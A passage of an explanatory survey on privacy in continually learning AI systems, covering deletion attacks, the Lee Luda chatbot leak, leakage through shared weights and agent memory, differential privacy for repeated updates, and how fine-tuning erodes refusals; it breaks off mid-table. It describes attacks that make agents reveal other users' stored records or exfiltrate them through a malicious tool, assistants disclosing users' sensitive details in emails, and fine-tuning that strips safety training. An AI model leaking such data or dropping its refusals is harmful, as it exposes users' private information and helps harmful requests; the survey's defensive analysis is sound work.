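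Batching also delays deletion, and Chourasia and Shah describe the legal deadline as typically a month. Deleting a large batch can also expose the data of someone who did not request deletion. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary user, Bob. A company lets people test a model and request deletion before it publishes the weights. The model does not reveal Bob's data, so he makes no request. The company then deletes everyone else's data in one batch and publishes a model that does reveal Bob's. He finds out too late, because the company cannot recall the published weights. The onion effect, in which removing some records exposes others, makes this a realistic concern.

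Withdrawing the old version prevents new attackers from getting it. This works best for a model that runs only on the company's servers, since downloaded copies of the weights remain in use. Even with a hosted model, an attacker may have saved the probabilities it gave for a particular person's data before the deletion. They can send the same queries to the new version and compare the probabilities.

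Companies can also limit what a hosted model returns. In Chen and colleagues' tests, returning only the highest probability barely affected the attack, while returning only the predicted label left it little better than guessing. But *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a later attack that needs only labels. It queries both versions of the model repeatedly, using added noise to change their answers.

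Chen and colleagues protected logistic regression well by adding noise when training both the model used before deletion and the one used after it. The attack scored between 0.51 and 0.52 at ε = 4.64, and no better than chance at ε = 0.7. Gupta and colleagues also found that modest noise stopped their attack on sharded training with a small loss of accuracy, but they acknowledge that their proof gives no useful guarantee at realistic settings.

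The results for language models were worse. Wu and colleagues added noise only when retraining after the deletion. Enough noise to remove most of the advantage an attacker gained from having both versions also left the new model barely better on the retained data than one with no fine-tuning. The noise did not prevent extraction from the old version alone. To protect against someone who had kept the old version, the developer would have had to train that version with privacy protection before anyone asked for deletion.

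## Leaks between users who share a model or a memory

A system can also leak private text to a stranger who is not attacking it and has only its current version. On 23 December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 after complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities. Kim (2021) reported in *The Korea Times* that the chatbot had also given out names, addresses and bank account numbers.

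Scatter Lab built the chatbot from other people's private conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service, which it had collected through two of its older apps, Text At and Science of Love. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The company also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database, and the chatbot replied by choosing one of them. A reply could therefore be a real woman's private message, even if the model had memorised nothing.

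Scatter Lab used messages from two existing products to build a new one, so this was reuse of service data rather than live learning. But a system that trains on its own users' conversations raises the same questions about consent and removing personal details.

The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021 for eight violations. Users of the older apps had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development", but the regulator considered this wording too vague for them to foresee a chatbot. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a note by a Korean law firm, says the regulator also objected to the company sharing the reply database without disguising people's identities. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, adds that the company had kept the data of people who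 had closed their accounts.

Scatter Lab had said in January 2021 that it would discard the database and the model once the investigations ended, Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded the people who sued up to 400,000 won each. The court rejected the company's argument that it had disguised the data well enough, and the company appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

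### Shared weights

Suppose Hannah, who buys property for a supermarket chain, tells an AI assistant that her company will pay up to £4.2 million for a warehouse in Leeds. For a rival to learn this figure through the model's weights, four things must happen:

- The provider includes Hannah's conversation in an update.
- Training makes the model likely enough to produce the figure.
- The rival uses the same updated weights.
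- The rival's question brings the figure out, by luck or on purpose.

A single mention in a large update will often not be enough for the second step. But GPT-2 XL reproduced some email addresses that had appeared only once in its training text, so one mention is sometimes enough. Later updates could also lead the model to output the figure if other customers discuss the same warehouse.

A provider can prevent the leak by not training on conversations, or make it less likely by filtering them. Filters work best on details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers. Hannah's sentence is sensitive only because of who might read it. It contains no name, address or account number, so a filter for personal details would probably let it through.

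Separate adapters prevent the leak at the third step. The provider keeps one shared model frozen and trains a small LoRA adapter for each customer. In the earlier LoRA example, 256 customers' adapters together would take up only as much space as the layer they adjust. The provider can still run many customers' requests through the shared weights together, which keeps costs down, and can delete a customer's adapter when that customer leaves.

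This design limits what the system can learn, because no customer benefits from another's experience. It also doesn't separate people within a company, so everyone at Hannah's firm would use the same add-on, including colleagues who are not supposed to know the bid.

### A forecast about competing customers

According to one argument, a shared model that could learn quickly from conversations would leak secrets between competing companies. This is a forecast, since such models are still at the research stage.

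The argument is that a shared model that learns quickly would remove a protection companies now use for AI agents. An outsider can trick an agent into giving away secrets when one conversation combines sensitive information, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. Any two of these are fairly safe without the third, so a company can protect an agent by keeping all three from meeting in the same conversation. With a shared model that keeps learning, Hannah could mention her price on Monday, and the weights would carry it into a conversation on Friday in which a rival asks about warehouse bids. The rival could also feed the model false information, which might then affect the advice it gives Hannah.

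The forecast assumes that the model learns from very few mentions, that every customer uses the same weights and that users can still get around its refusals. The first assumption is hard to separate from the benefit of quick learning, because a model that can remember a supplier's new address after one mention can also remember a bid, unless it has a way to distinguish what it should keep. Sharing weights between customers is a design choice that providers would have a strong commercial reason to avoid. The forecast therefore gives good reason to keep each customer's learned weights separate, but weaker reason to expect that providers will fail to do so.

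### Memory shared between users or agents

The figure can also leak while the weights stay frozen, if the system saves Hannah's request in a memory that it uses for other people. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested this route on agents that store each past request together with the solution they produced. When a new request q arrives, the agent compares it with every stored request qᵢ, using a similarity score f, and copies the closest matches into its prompt as examples:

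E(q, M) = the k records in memory M with the highest f(q, qᵢ)

This rule does not depend on who wrote the record. The attacker asks the agent to return its examples, in a form that fits its normal output, instead of doing the task.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested the attack on a medical-records agent, which retrieved four examples per request, and a shopping agent, which retrieved three. Both used GPT-4o and had 200 stored records. With 30 requests, the attack extracted 50 different past queries from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The agents had retrieved only 55 and 27 different records in total, so the attack extracted nearly all the queries that reached their prompts. The attack was limited because different requests often retrieved the same records.

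The retrieval method made a large difference. The attack extracted 50 queries when the medical agent matched requests by spelling (edit distance) and 20 when it matched them by meaning, using a standard language model.

The paper concludes that larger memories carry more risk, and the total number of exposed queries did rise with memory size. The attack on the medical agent extracted 31 queries from a memory of 50 records and 59 from a memory of 500. But the share extracted fell from 62% to 12%, so for the same number of requests, any one person's record was less likely to be exposed in the larger memory. An attacker can send more requests, though, and the number of queries extracted was still rising steadily at 50 requests.

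These agents had no separation between users. The paper suggests adding it but did not test it. The simplest version changes the rule so that the agent searches only M_u, the records that user u may read:

E(q, M_u) = the k records in M_u with the highest f(q, qᵢ)

No wording of a rival's request can then bring Hannah's record into the prompt. Telling the model to keep other users' records secret is a much weaker protection, because the records are still in the prompt and a rival may get the model to reveal them.

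Access rules also have to cover notes made from the records. Anthropic's "dreaming" process can find patterns across several agents' sessions, so one note may combine Hannah's bid with a colleague's work. Unless the system records which sessions a note came from, it cannot apply the right access rules to the note. A cautious rule would show the note only to people who may read all of its sources. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) also recommend limiting how much is kept in memory and for how long, which would leave less to expose if an access rule failed.

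Even when users are separated, Hannah's own agent can send her records elsewhere. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack through an outside tool that the agent uses, such as a search service. The tool's influence persists in the agent's memory, so the tool can keep extracting records in later sessions. The attack recovered up to 80% of records when the user could trigger it without limit, and 47% with 20 triggers. A developer would therefore also need to control what the agent sends to each tool.

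### A user's own memory in the wrong setting

Hannah could even leak the figure herself without noticing. If she asks the assistant to draft an email to the warehouse's seller, it may include her top price from memory. Access rules based on identity do not prevent this, because the assistant is allowed to read that record. The leak is a privacy violation under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a bank.

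*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make this mistake. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 personal details each, and pairs each person with about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. For each task, GPT-5 answered as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy, judging which details were necessary to share and which were inappropriate. The benchmark counts only the details on which all three agreed. The tested model received all of a person's details as memories and wrote each message five times, and another model checked which details the messages revealed.

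The violation rate is the share of details that the model revealed at least once in a task where they did not belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that it included. Both are needed because a model that reveals nothing would have no violations but would be useless.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
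| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These rates accumulate over every task and every attempt, so they do not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak. If a detail had a 1% chance of appearing in each message where it did not belong, independently of the others, it would have a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 such messages and an 87% chance in 200. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. The accumulated rate is the relevant one for a long-term user because a leak cannot be undone once the recipient has read it.

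Telling models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they then tended to share everything or nothing. Models usually recognised which area of life was relevant but shared too much within it. A loan officer may need to know Hannah's income, for example, but not that her brother once paid off her debts. A system that loads only financial memories for a financial task would keep her medical history out of the message but could still reveal the debts.

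The ranking deserves some caution because GPT-5 set the correct answers and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only alongside others and much of the released data lacks labels. All eight models also date from 2025 or earlier.

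Later work shows that training can change these rates in either direction. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model of 4 billion weights to judge what each setting allows. After 48 tasks, its violation rate on *CIMemories* was below 5%, down from about 26% before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can have the opposite effect. A model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer stored details where they do not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An update that contains no private data could therefore make a system leak more from its memory.

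### Memory in current products

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial products in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 kinds of personal detail, chose values that a model would be unlikely to guess, and discussed these details with each product. In one set of accounts, the details came up naturally in ordinary tasks. In the other, they appeared in pasted text that contained phrases such as "remember this", as a forwarded email might. The researchers then checked the memory page, if there was one, and questioned the product in new sessions. They repeated the questions after deleting all memories and chats.

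| Product | Details stored, ordinary chats | Details stored, pasted text | Leakage after deletion, ordinary chats | Leakage after deletion, pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 84% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Replika | 59% | 47% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 40% | 65% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 34% | 45% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 31% | 47% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The deletion columns show results from direct questions about each detail. Copilot's drop from 23.8% to 1.9% has no obvious explanation, and the individual figures may be unreliable because there were only two invented people. Rates near zero could also reflect lucky guesses, but guessing is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's results, which included a specific bowel disease and the approval of a US work visa. If several people, such as a family, share an account, one could delete a conversation and another could still bring up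 its contents.

Users also could not see everything the products had stored. After ordinary chats, specific questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page showed. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details on a memory page, yet both could recall some. A user who checks the page before deciding what to delete would miss those details.

The researchers also tested whether Gemini would reveal stored details when it sent emails for the user. It disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The details included immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. The user had not mentioned any of them in that conversation. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked much less often, at about 10%. The paper presents this test as an example of hostile outside text, so the rate for ordinary emails may be lower.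 Planted memories, which use such text to change what a system remembers, are a separate danger.

Jarin and colleagues report that all five products have memory on by default, as does Grok, but Mistral's assistant does not. Memory and training have separate settings. If Hannah turns memory off, her price should stay out of later emails, but the provider could still train on the conversation. If she only opts out of training, the assistant can still save the price and repeat it to the seller. A business that wants protection against every kind of leak needs separate commitments on training, on who shares a memory and on what the assistant may send out.

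Jarin and colleagues propose that products ask for consent before saving details in sensitive categories, such as health, and require a password or PIN before using them. Their results suggest that protecting identifiers alone is not enough. A PIN would do little to protect Hannah's bid, which isn't in an obviously sensitive category. For details like that, the assistant could list the memories it used in a draft and let her remove any of them before it sends the email.

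## Limiting leakage when updates never stop

A developer who wants every customer to benefit from what a model learns can't rely on separate adapters and needs another way to limit what the shared weights reveal about each person. Differential privacy can do this for a series of releases as well as for a single model. How much it reduces the model's performance depends mainly on how many updates include each person's data, and on whether the guarantee protects one record, one person or everything in an update.

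### How the privacy loss adds up

If a person's data enters 52 weekly updates, each at ε = 1, the basic composition rule adds the values together and guarantees only ε = 52. Including their data can multiply the probability of what an attacker sees by up to e in one release, but by up to e⁵², a 23-digit number, across all 52, so the combined guarantee is too weak to be useful.

Simple addition assumes that every release leaks as much as it possibly can, always in the direction that helps the attacker. Random noise makes this very unlikely, so tighter accounting can promise a lower total in return for a small δ, the slight excess over the bound. Henzinger and Safavi, in *Securing Dynamic Data*, give one such rule, advanced composition:

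ε_total = Σᵢ εᵢ(e^εᵢ − 1) + √(2 ln(1/δ) Σᵢ εᵢ²)

With δ at one in a million, 365 daily updates at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 13.9 under this rule, compared with 36.5 by simple addition. The rule only helps when each update has a small ε. For 52 updates at ε = 1, it gives 127, compared with 52 by simple addition.

Better accounting exists for noise drawn from a normal distribution. It uses a different measure of privacy loss, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose parameter ρ adds up across releases. Andersson and Pagh (2023), in *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation*, give the conversion back to ε:

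ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

At the same δ, an update with ε = 1 has a ρ of about 0.0175. Over a year of weekly updates, ρ adds up to 0.91, which converts to ε = 8 instead of 52. After ten years, ε is about 31. Tighter accounting greatly slows the growth, but a person who contributes to every update still loses protection for as long as the updates continue.

If a person's data enters only one update, their privacy loss doesn't grow with later updates. Henzinger and Safavi explain this with two rules. Under parallel composition, when private calculations are run on separate groups of people, each person's privacy loss comes only from the calculation on their own group. Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from a private result without going back to the data reveals nothing further about the data. Suppose a patient's record enters the March update at ε = 1 and the developer never uses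 it again. Every later snapshot built on the March weights is post-processing for that patient, so the guarantee stays at 1.

Replay and full retraining on accumulated data both lose this advantage because they reuse old records in one update after another, which leaves the longest-standing customers with the weakest guarantee. A developer who wants to limit forgetting and keep a fixed guarantee could replay only public data, or count each reuse of a record and stop using it once it reaches a set limit.

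Henzinger and Safavi point out that the usual composition theorems assume a fixed dataset, whereas users of a live product may change what they type after seeing its answers. They describe a stricter definition of privacy for this case. An adversary repeatedly submits a pair of possible inputs, choosing each pair after seeing all the earlier outputs. The system secretly receives either the first input from every pair or the second from every pair, and it is private if the adversary can't tell which. The deletion guarantee for sharded training failed because it didn't protect against requests that depended on earlier outputs.

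### Records, people and groups

*Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two levels of privacy. Event-level privacy hides a single event, such as one visit to a website. That is enough for the paper's first example, a site where people checked their symptoms during the swine flu pandemic, because most people would use it only once. User-level privacy hides a person's entire history, however many entries it has and however they mix with other people's. This suits a search engine, which one person may use thousands of times.

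A record-level guarantee of ε weakens to kε for a person with k records under a rule called group privacy. If a customer contributed 200 messages, each protected at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for that customer is only ε = 20.

By the same calculation, person-level protection is weaker for a secret that several people share. If Hannah and 19 colleagues all discuss their top price for the warehouse with the assistant, a guarantee of ε = 1 per person becomes ε = 20 for the price. Protecting the company's secret requires a guarantee that treats everything from the company as one unit, and the developer has to choose that unit before training.

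Dwork and colleagues proved that some continually published statistics can't have user-level protection without becoming useless. These are quantities that can make large jumps many times. The error needed for this protection grows with both the size and the number of the jumps.

### The tree method for running totals

Training is mostly addition, so private training relies on a method for publishing running totals. The simplest case is a counter. At each step an event either happens or doesn't, and the system publishes the number of events so far. The aim is to hide whether any particular event happened.

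The usual tool is Laplace noise, a random number whose standard deviation is √2 times a scale b. If one person can change a count by at most 1, adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε makes that count private at level ε.

A system can add noise to a series of T totals in two obvious ways. It can add fresh noise to every total, but the first event affects all T totals. Each total can therefore use only 1/T of the allowance and needs noise of scale T/ε. Alternatively, the system can add noise to each step once and sum the noisy steps. Each event then affects only one noisy number, but the last total contains T separate pieces of noise.

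Dwork and colleagues and Chan, Shi and Song (2010) found a compromise that works much better for long series, the tree method:

1. Divide the series into blocks of one step, then blocks of two, four, eight and so on, up to the full length.
2. When a block is complete, add up its events, add noise once and store the result.
3. To publish a total, divide the steps so far into as few complete blocks as possible and add their stored values.

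With eight steps, the total after step 7 is the sum of three blocks: steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and step 7. Each event belongs to four blocks, of lengths one, two, four and eight, so the noise added to each block's sum needs a scale of 4/ε.

The advantage is clear with 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million. Each event belongs to 21 blocks, and each total uses at most 20. The noise in a total has a standard deviation of at most √20 × √2 × 21/ε, or about 133/ε.

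| Method | Noisy values that one event affects | Most noise terms in one total | Standard deviation of the noise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each total | 1,048,576 | 1 | about 1.5 million/ε |
| Separate noise on each step | 1 | 1,048,576 | about 1,450/ε |
| Tree | 21 | 20 | about 133/ε |

The tree helps less with short series. Over 52 weekly steps, this version has a worst-case standard deviation of about 22/ε, compared with about 10/ε for separate noise on each step. With normally distributed noise, belonging to several blocks requires less extra noise, and by Andersson and Pagh's formula the tree has slightly less noise than the separate-noise method even at 52 steps.

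The amount of noise also varies from step to step. The total after step 511 is the sum of nine blocks, but the total after step 512 is a single block, so its noise has a third of the standard deviation. A developer using a plain tree would do better to release the snapshot from step 512.

The tree needs a planned length, but a system can keep going by starting a new tree, twice as long, whenever the old one fills up. Each event still belongs to only one tree. Doubling the series from 2²⁰ to 2²¹ steps raises the worst-case noise by only about 7%, so the noise grows slowly enough for the system to keep releasing totals indefinitely, as long as each person contributes once.

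No method can avoid this slow growth. In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved that the expected size of the largest error in a series of n totals must grow at least as fast as (log n)² for a guarantee without δ, and as (log n)^1.5 for one with a small fixed δ. The tree method already achieves both rates. In outline, if the noise were too small in enough of the blocks, an attacker who knew every event but one could work out the missing one. The proof holds even for a system that has the whole series in advance, so the growth in error comes from publishing every running total.

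Even when a system's outputs are private, its memory may still hold exact figures that a hacker or a court order could expose. Dwork and colleagues' version of the counter also protects against this by starting the stored count at a random number, so the exact count is never in memory. Protecting against one intrusion reduces accuracy only slightly, but they proved that any counter that stays private through k intrusions has an error of at least about √k.

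### Training as a running total

In ordinary training, each step subtracts a multiple of the latest gradient from the weights. If η stays the same, the weights after t steps are

θ_t = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t)

where θ₀ holds the starting weights and g₁ to g_t are the gradients. The expression in brackets is a running total, so the tree method can supply the noise.

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, adds fresh noise at every step. It needs much less noise if each batch is a random sample of the data, because an attacker can't know whether a given record was in the batch. If a batch contains one record in a thousand, the developer can reduce the noise for that step roughly a thousandfold. But a system that learns from data as it arrives can't sample from the whole dataset, because it doesn't have all of it yet. Training on phones has a similar problem. Phones only join a training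 round when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so the developer can't choose them at random.

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, removed the need for random samples with a method called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader). In its basic form, each training step works as follows:

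1. Calculate the gradient for each example and shorten it if it exceeds a fixed length, so that no example can move the model too far.
2. Add the batch's gradients to the tree.
3. Read the noisy total of all gradients so far.
4. Set the weights to θ₀ minus η times that total.

The guarantee holds for data in any order, even one chosen by an attacker. It also holds even though each gradient depends on earlier noisy models. The cap in the first step also limits how much one hostile contributor can change the model.

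DP-FTRL is equivalent to ordinary training with noise that partly cancels out. If b_t is the noise in the running total after step t, the noise added at that step is b_t − b_{t−1}, so each step removes some of the noise from the step before. In tests on three image datasets and one dataset of programming questions, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without random sampling. With random sampling, DP-SGD did better at strict privacy levels for the same amount of computing, but DP-FTRL could match it with somewhat larger batches or more steps.

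Reusing data complicates the privacy accounting, and the first published version of the paper contained an error. Its proof for training several times on the same data with a single tree did not account for one person contributing more than once to the same block. Kairouz and colleagues corrected the theorem and reran the affected experiments. For long training runs, the correction raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes DP-SGD. Canary audits over a whole series of releases, like those of Michel and colleagues, might catch such a mistake, but only if the real leakage exceeded the stated guarantee by enough to measure.

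### Better noise through matrix factorisation

The tree is one example of a broader approach, matrix factorisation. Let A be a grid with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying a list of inputs x by A gives all the running totals at once. The method splits A into two grids, L and R, with A = LR, and publishes

L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz

R combines the inputs, z adds noise to those combinations, and L turns them into totals. The true totals come out unchanged, with noise Lz on top. By Andersson and Pagh's formula, the variance of the noise in the i-th total is

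Δ² × ‖Lᵢ‖² / (2ρ)

where ‖Lᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries in row i of L, and Δ² is the largest sum of squared entries in any column of R. Δ measures how far one input can move the noisy values.

In a series of four steps, adding separate noise to each step means that R leaves the inputs unchanged and L equals A. Then Δ² is 1 and the last row of L has four ones, so the variance of the last total is 4/(2ρ). It is better to use the same grid for L and R, with 1 on the diagonal and 1/2, 3/8 and 5/16 on the successive diagonals below it. Multiplying this grid by itself gives A; for example, the bottom-left entry is 5/16 + 3/16 + 3/16 + 5/16 = 1. Δ² and the last row's sum of squares are now both about 1.49, so the variance drops to about 2.2/(2ρ), a little over half the earlier value.

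Andersson and Pagh compare the methods for long series. The storage column shows how the memory needed grows with the number of steps, T.

| Method | Largest variance, relative to the tree | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | log T |
| Tree that also uses overlapping blocks to improve each estimate | 0.5 | log T |
| Andersson and Pagh's smooth tree | 0.25 | log T |
| Best factorisation with square grids | 0.049 | T |

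The noise from the best factorisation has a standard deviation about 4.5 times smaller than the tree's, but storage is its disadvantage. In training, each stored item is as large as the model. After 2,000 steps, a tree needs about 13 items, while a simple implementation of the best factorisation needs around 2,000. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes for the tree and 32 terabytes for the best factorisation. The smooth tree is somewhat less accurate than the best factorisation but keeps storage low, and its noise is the same size at every step.

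### Google's keyboard models

The clearest evidence from a live product comes from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google had trained and launched more than twenty Gboard language models with DP-FTRL. The models suggest the next word, complete phrases and choose between possible corrections. They have 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

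Google uses federated learning, in which the typed text stays on the phone. In each round, at least 6,500 phones train the current model on their own text, limit the size of the resulting change in its weights, and send that change to the server. The server adds the changes together with noise from a tree. The privacy guarantee covers everything one phone contributes while training one model, so it is a person-level guarantee for someone with a single phone.

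Each phone also has a timer that stops it from taking part again for one to six days. The table shows next-word models for five markets. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the word the user finally typed, and the changes come from live tests that compared each model with the one it replaced. An n-gram model predicts words from counts of short word sequences.

| Market | Phones, estimated | Most rounds for one phone | ρ | Model it replaced | Change in accuracy |
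|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (English) | 15 million | 2 | 0.25 | Neural network without privacy | +0.15% |
| Brazil | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | Neural network without privacy | +0.29% |
| Spain | 4.2 million | 3 | 0.35 | Earlier private network | +0.48% |
| Germany | 3.2 million | 4 | 0.48 | N-gram | +12.49% |
| Portugal | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.86 | N-gram | +7.82% |

Adding privacy protection barely reduced performance in the US and Brazil, where the new models replaced similar ones without it, though American users picked the suggestions 0.3% less often. The large gains in Germany and Portugal come mostly from replacing an older kind of model, so they reveal little about how privacy protection affects performance.

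Having many users makes it possible to add more noise without losing quality. In several tests, Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones per round with a noise setting of 0.54 gave about the same final quality as 6,500 phones with a setting of 7. Using thirteen times as many phones allowed about thirteen times as much noise, which gives a far stronger privacy guarantee but requires more computing and more users. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone's turn comes round again after about 153 rounds at most, so a run of 3,000 rounds would use each phone about 20 times. Training first on public web text helped by saving about 1,000 rounds.

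For seven models that choose between corrections, the paper states ε directly, with δ at one in ten billion. The ε values range from 5.1 for Russian to 9.6 for European Portuguese. An ε of 9.6 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of up to about 14,000, so the guarantee alone does not rule out serious leaks. The guarantee also applies only to phones that follow the rules, and it excludes the modest privacy loss from tuning the training settings.

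A phone can contribute to more than one model, and the stated guarantees cover each model separately. Google trained an earlier next-word model for Spain at ρ = 0.81, its replacement at 0.35 and a correction model at 0.89. A phone that took part in all three would have a total ρ of 2.05, which converts to an ε of about 16. Google made differential privacy a condition for launching any future Gboard language model, but that rule doesn't limit a phone's total ρ over the years. Someone who keeps the same phone and language would need such a limit to know how well their data is protected across all the models.

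Google also used secure aggregation to train the US and Spanish models. This cryptographic method shows the server only the sum of many phones' changes. It protects people from anyone who might inspect individual phones' changes on the server, while differential privacy protects them from anyone who studies the finished model. Training was noticeably slower with secure aggregation. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) expect trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor, to play a larger role in future features based on generative AI.

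### How much a private update can teach

A guarantee that hides the whole update set would protect against any comparison of two snapshots, but it would also make the update almost worthless. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving the new rate of a tax that changed last month, and an update includes 10,000 documents that state the new rate. If the guarantee covers all of them together at ε = 1, the updated model can have at most a 2.7% chance of giving the right answer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that a new model can't be much more useful than the old one if it reveals nothing significant about its update set.

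A record-level guarantee avoids this problem because it weakens as more records contain the same information. At ε = 0.01 per document, the bound for all 10,000 documents is ε = 100, which is too loose to limit what the model can learn about the tax. Private training can therefore teach a model what many people know while hiding what only one person said. For example, Gboard can learn a new slang word once enough people type it, without learning one person's passport number.

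The drawback is that this protection limits what a model can learn from one person, whether it is a useful fact or a secret. If a single customer mentions a supplier's new address, a shared model with person-level protection at ε = 1 can barely learn it. A system in which everyone shares the weights therefore can't both learn from one mention and provide strong person-level privacy, so such facts belong in the customer's own memory or adapter. A looser guarantee permits more learning, but at ε = 8 the bound no longer prevents the model from repeating the address to anyone who asks. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that their models needed a large ε to improve at all.

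The private models trained by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues lost about half their accuracy, while Google's lost almost none. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. They trained from scratch on under a million tokens, while Google started from models trained on public text and had data from millions of phones. A firm that wants to update a model on the email of 500 employees is closer to the first case. At the same noise setting, averaging over 500 people instead of 6,500 leaves 13 times as much noise in each step. Neither experiment shows how much private updates would degrade a model with billions of weights. Privately fine-tuned language models also tend to make up facts, a problem that next-word accuracy would not measure.

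This trade-off is worse for small groups. Among the next-word models, the one for Portugal had the fewest phones and the weakest privacy guarantee. To give its users the same protection as Americans, Google would have had to add more noise or train for fewer rounds, and either could have made the keyboard worse.

New categories can leak information even in large groups. *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* (2024) names this kind of leak in its title. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model adds "Fabry disease" to its list of possible answers when the first patient with that condition arrives. Anyone who sees the new list learns that such a patient exists, however much noise the hospital added to the weights. This violates differential privacy without δ at any ε, because one record changes the probability of a result from zero to a positive number.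 The hospital can avoid the leak by taking its list from a published classification of diseases before it looks at any records.

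## How ordinary learning wears down safety training

Private training limits how much one person's data can change a model, but it does little to limit the combined effect of thousands of similar records. In most ordinary data, someone asks for something and gets it, so the data contains many examples of helping and almost none of refusing. An update on this data can therefore make the model more likely to do harm, even if no single record is harmful.

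Researchers have proposed several causes. New training may overwrite the habit of refusing, training on one narrow fault may spread to unrelated behaviour, and stored experience may push an agent to finish whatever task it is given. In some experiments, however, safety survived later training or even improved with ordinary use.

### Training that overwrites refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. According to Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), Qi's team removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning on adversarial examples, and found that harmless data also weakened it, though less. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 follow-up by He and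 colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients. Fine-tuning on those examples made the model less safe. A filter for harmful text would probably let them through.

This may be ordinary catastrophic forgetting, since training on data without requests the model should refuse does nothing to preserve its refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more specific explanations from earlier research. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a reply, or depend on a small share of the weights. The model may also tend to return to the behaviour it learned in its first and much longer stage of training, an effect known as elasticity.

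As a hypothetical example, suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time, so the odds of "Sure" are 1 to 49. If an update full of helpful answers multiplies those odds by 50, the model will open with "Sure" about half the time, and when it does, it is likely to go on to comply.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety also declines when a model produces its own training material. The study examined Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternately sets and solves coding problems while a program checks the answers. The table shows results before and after this self-training. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000.

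| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals to write malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
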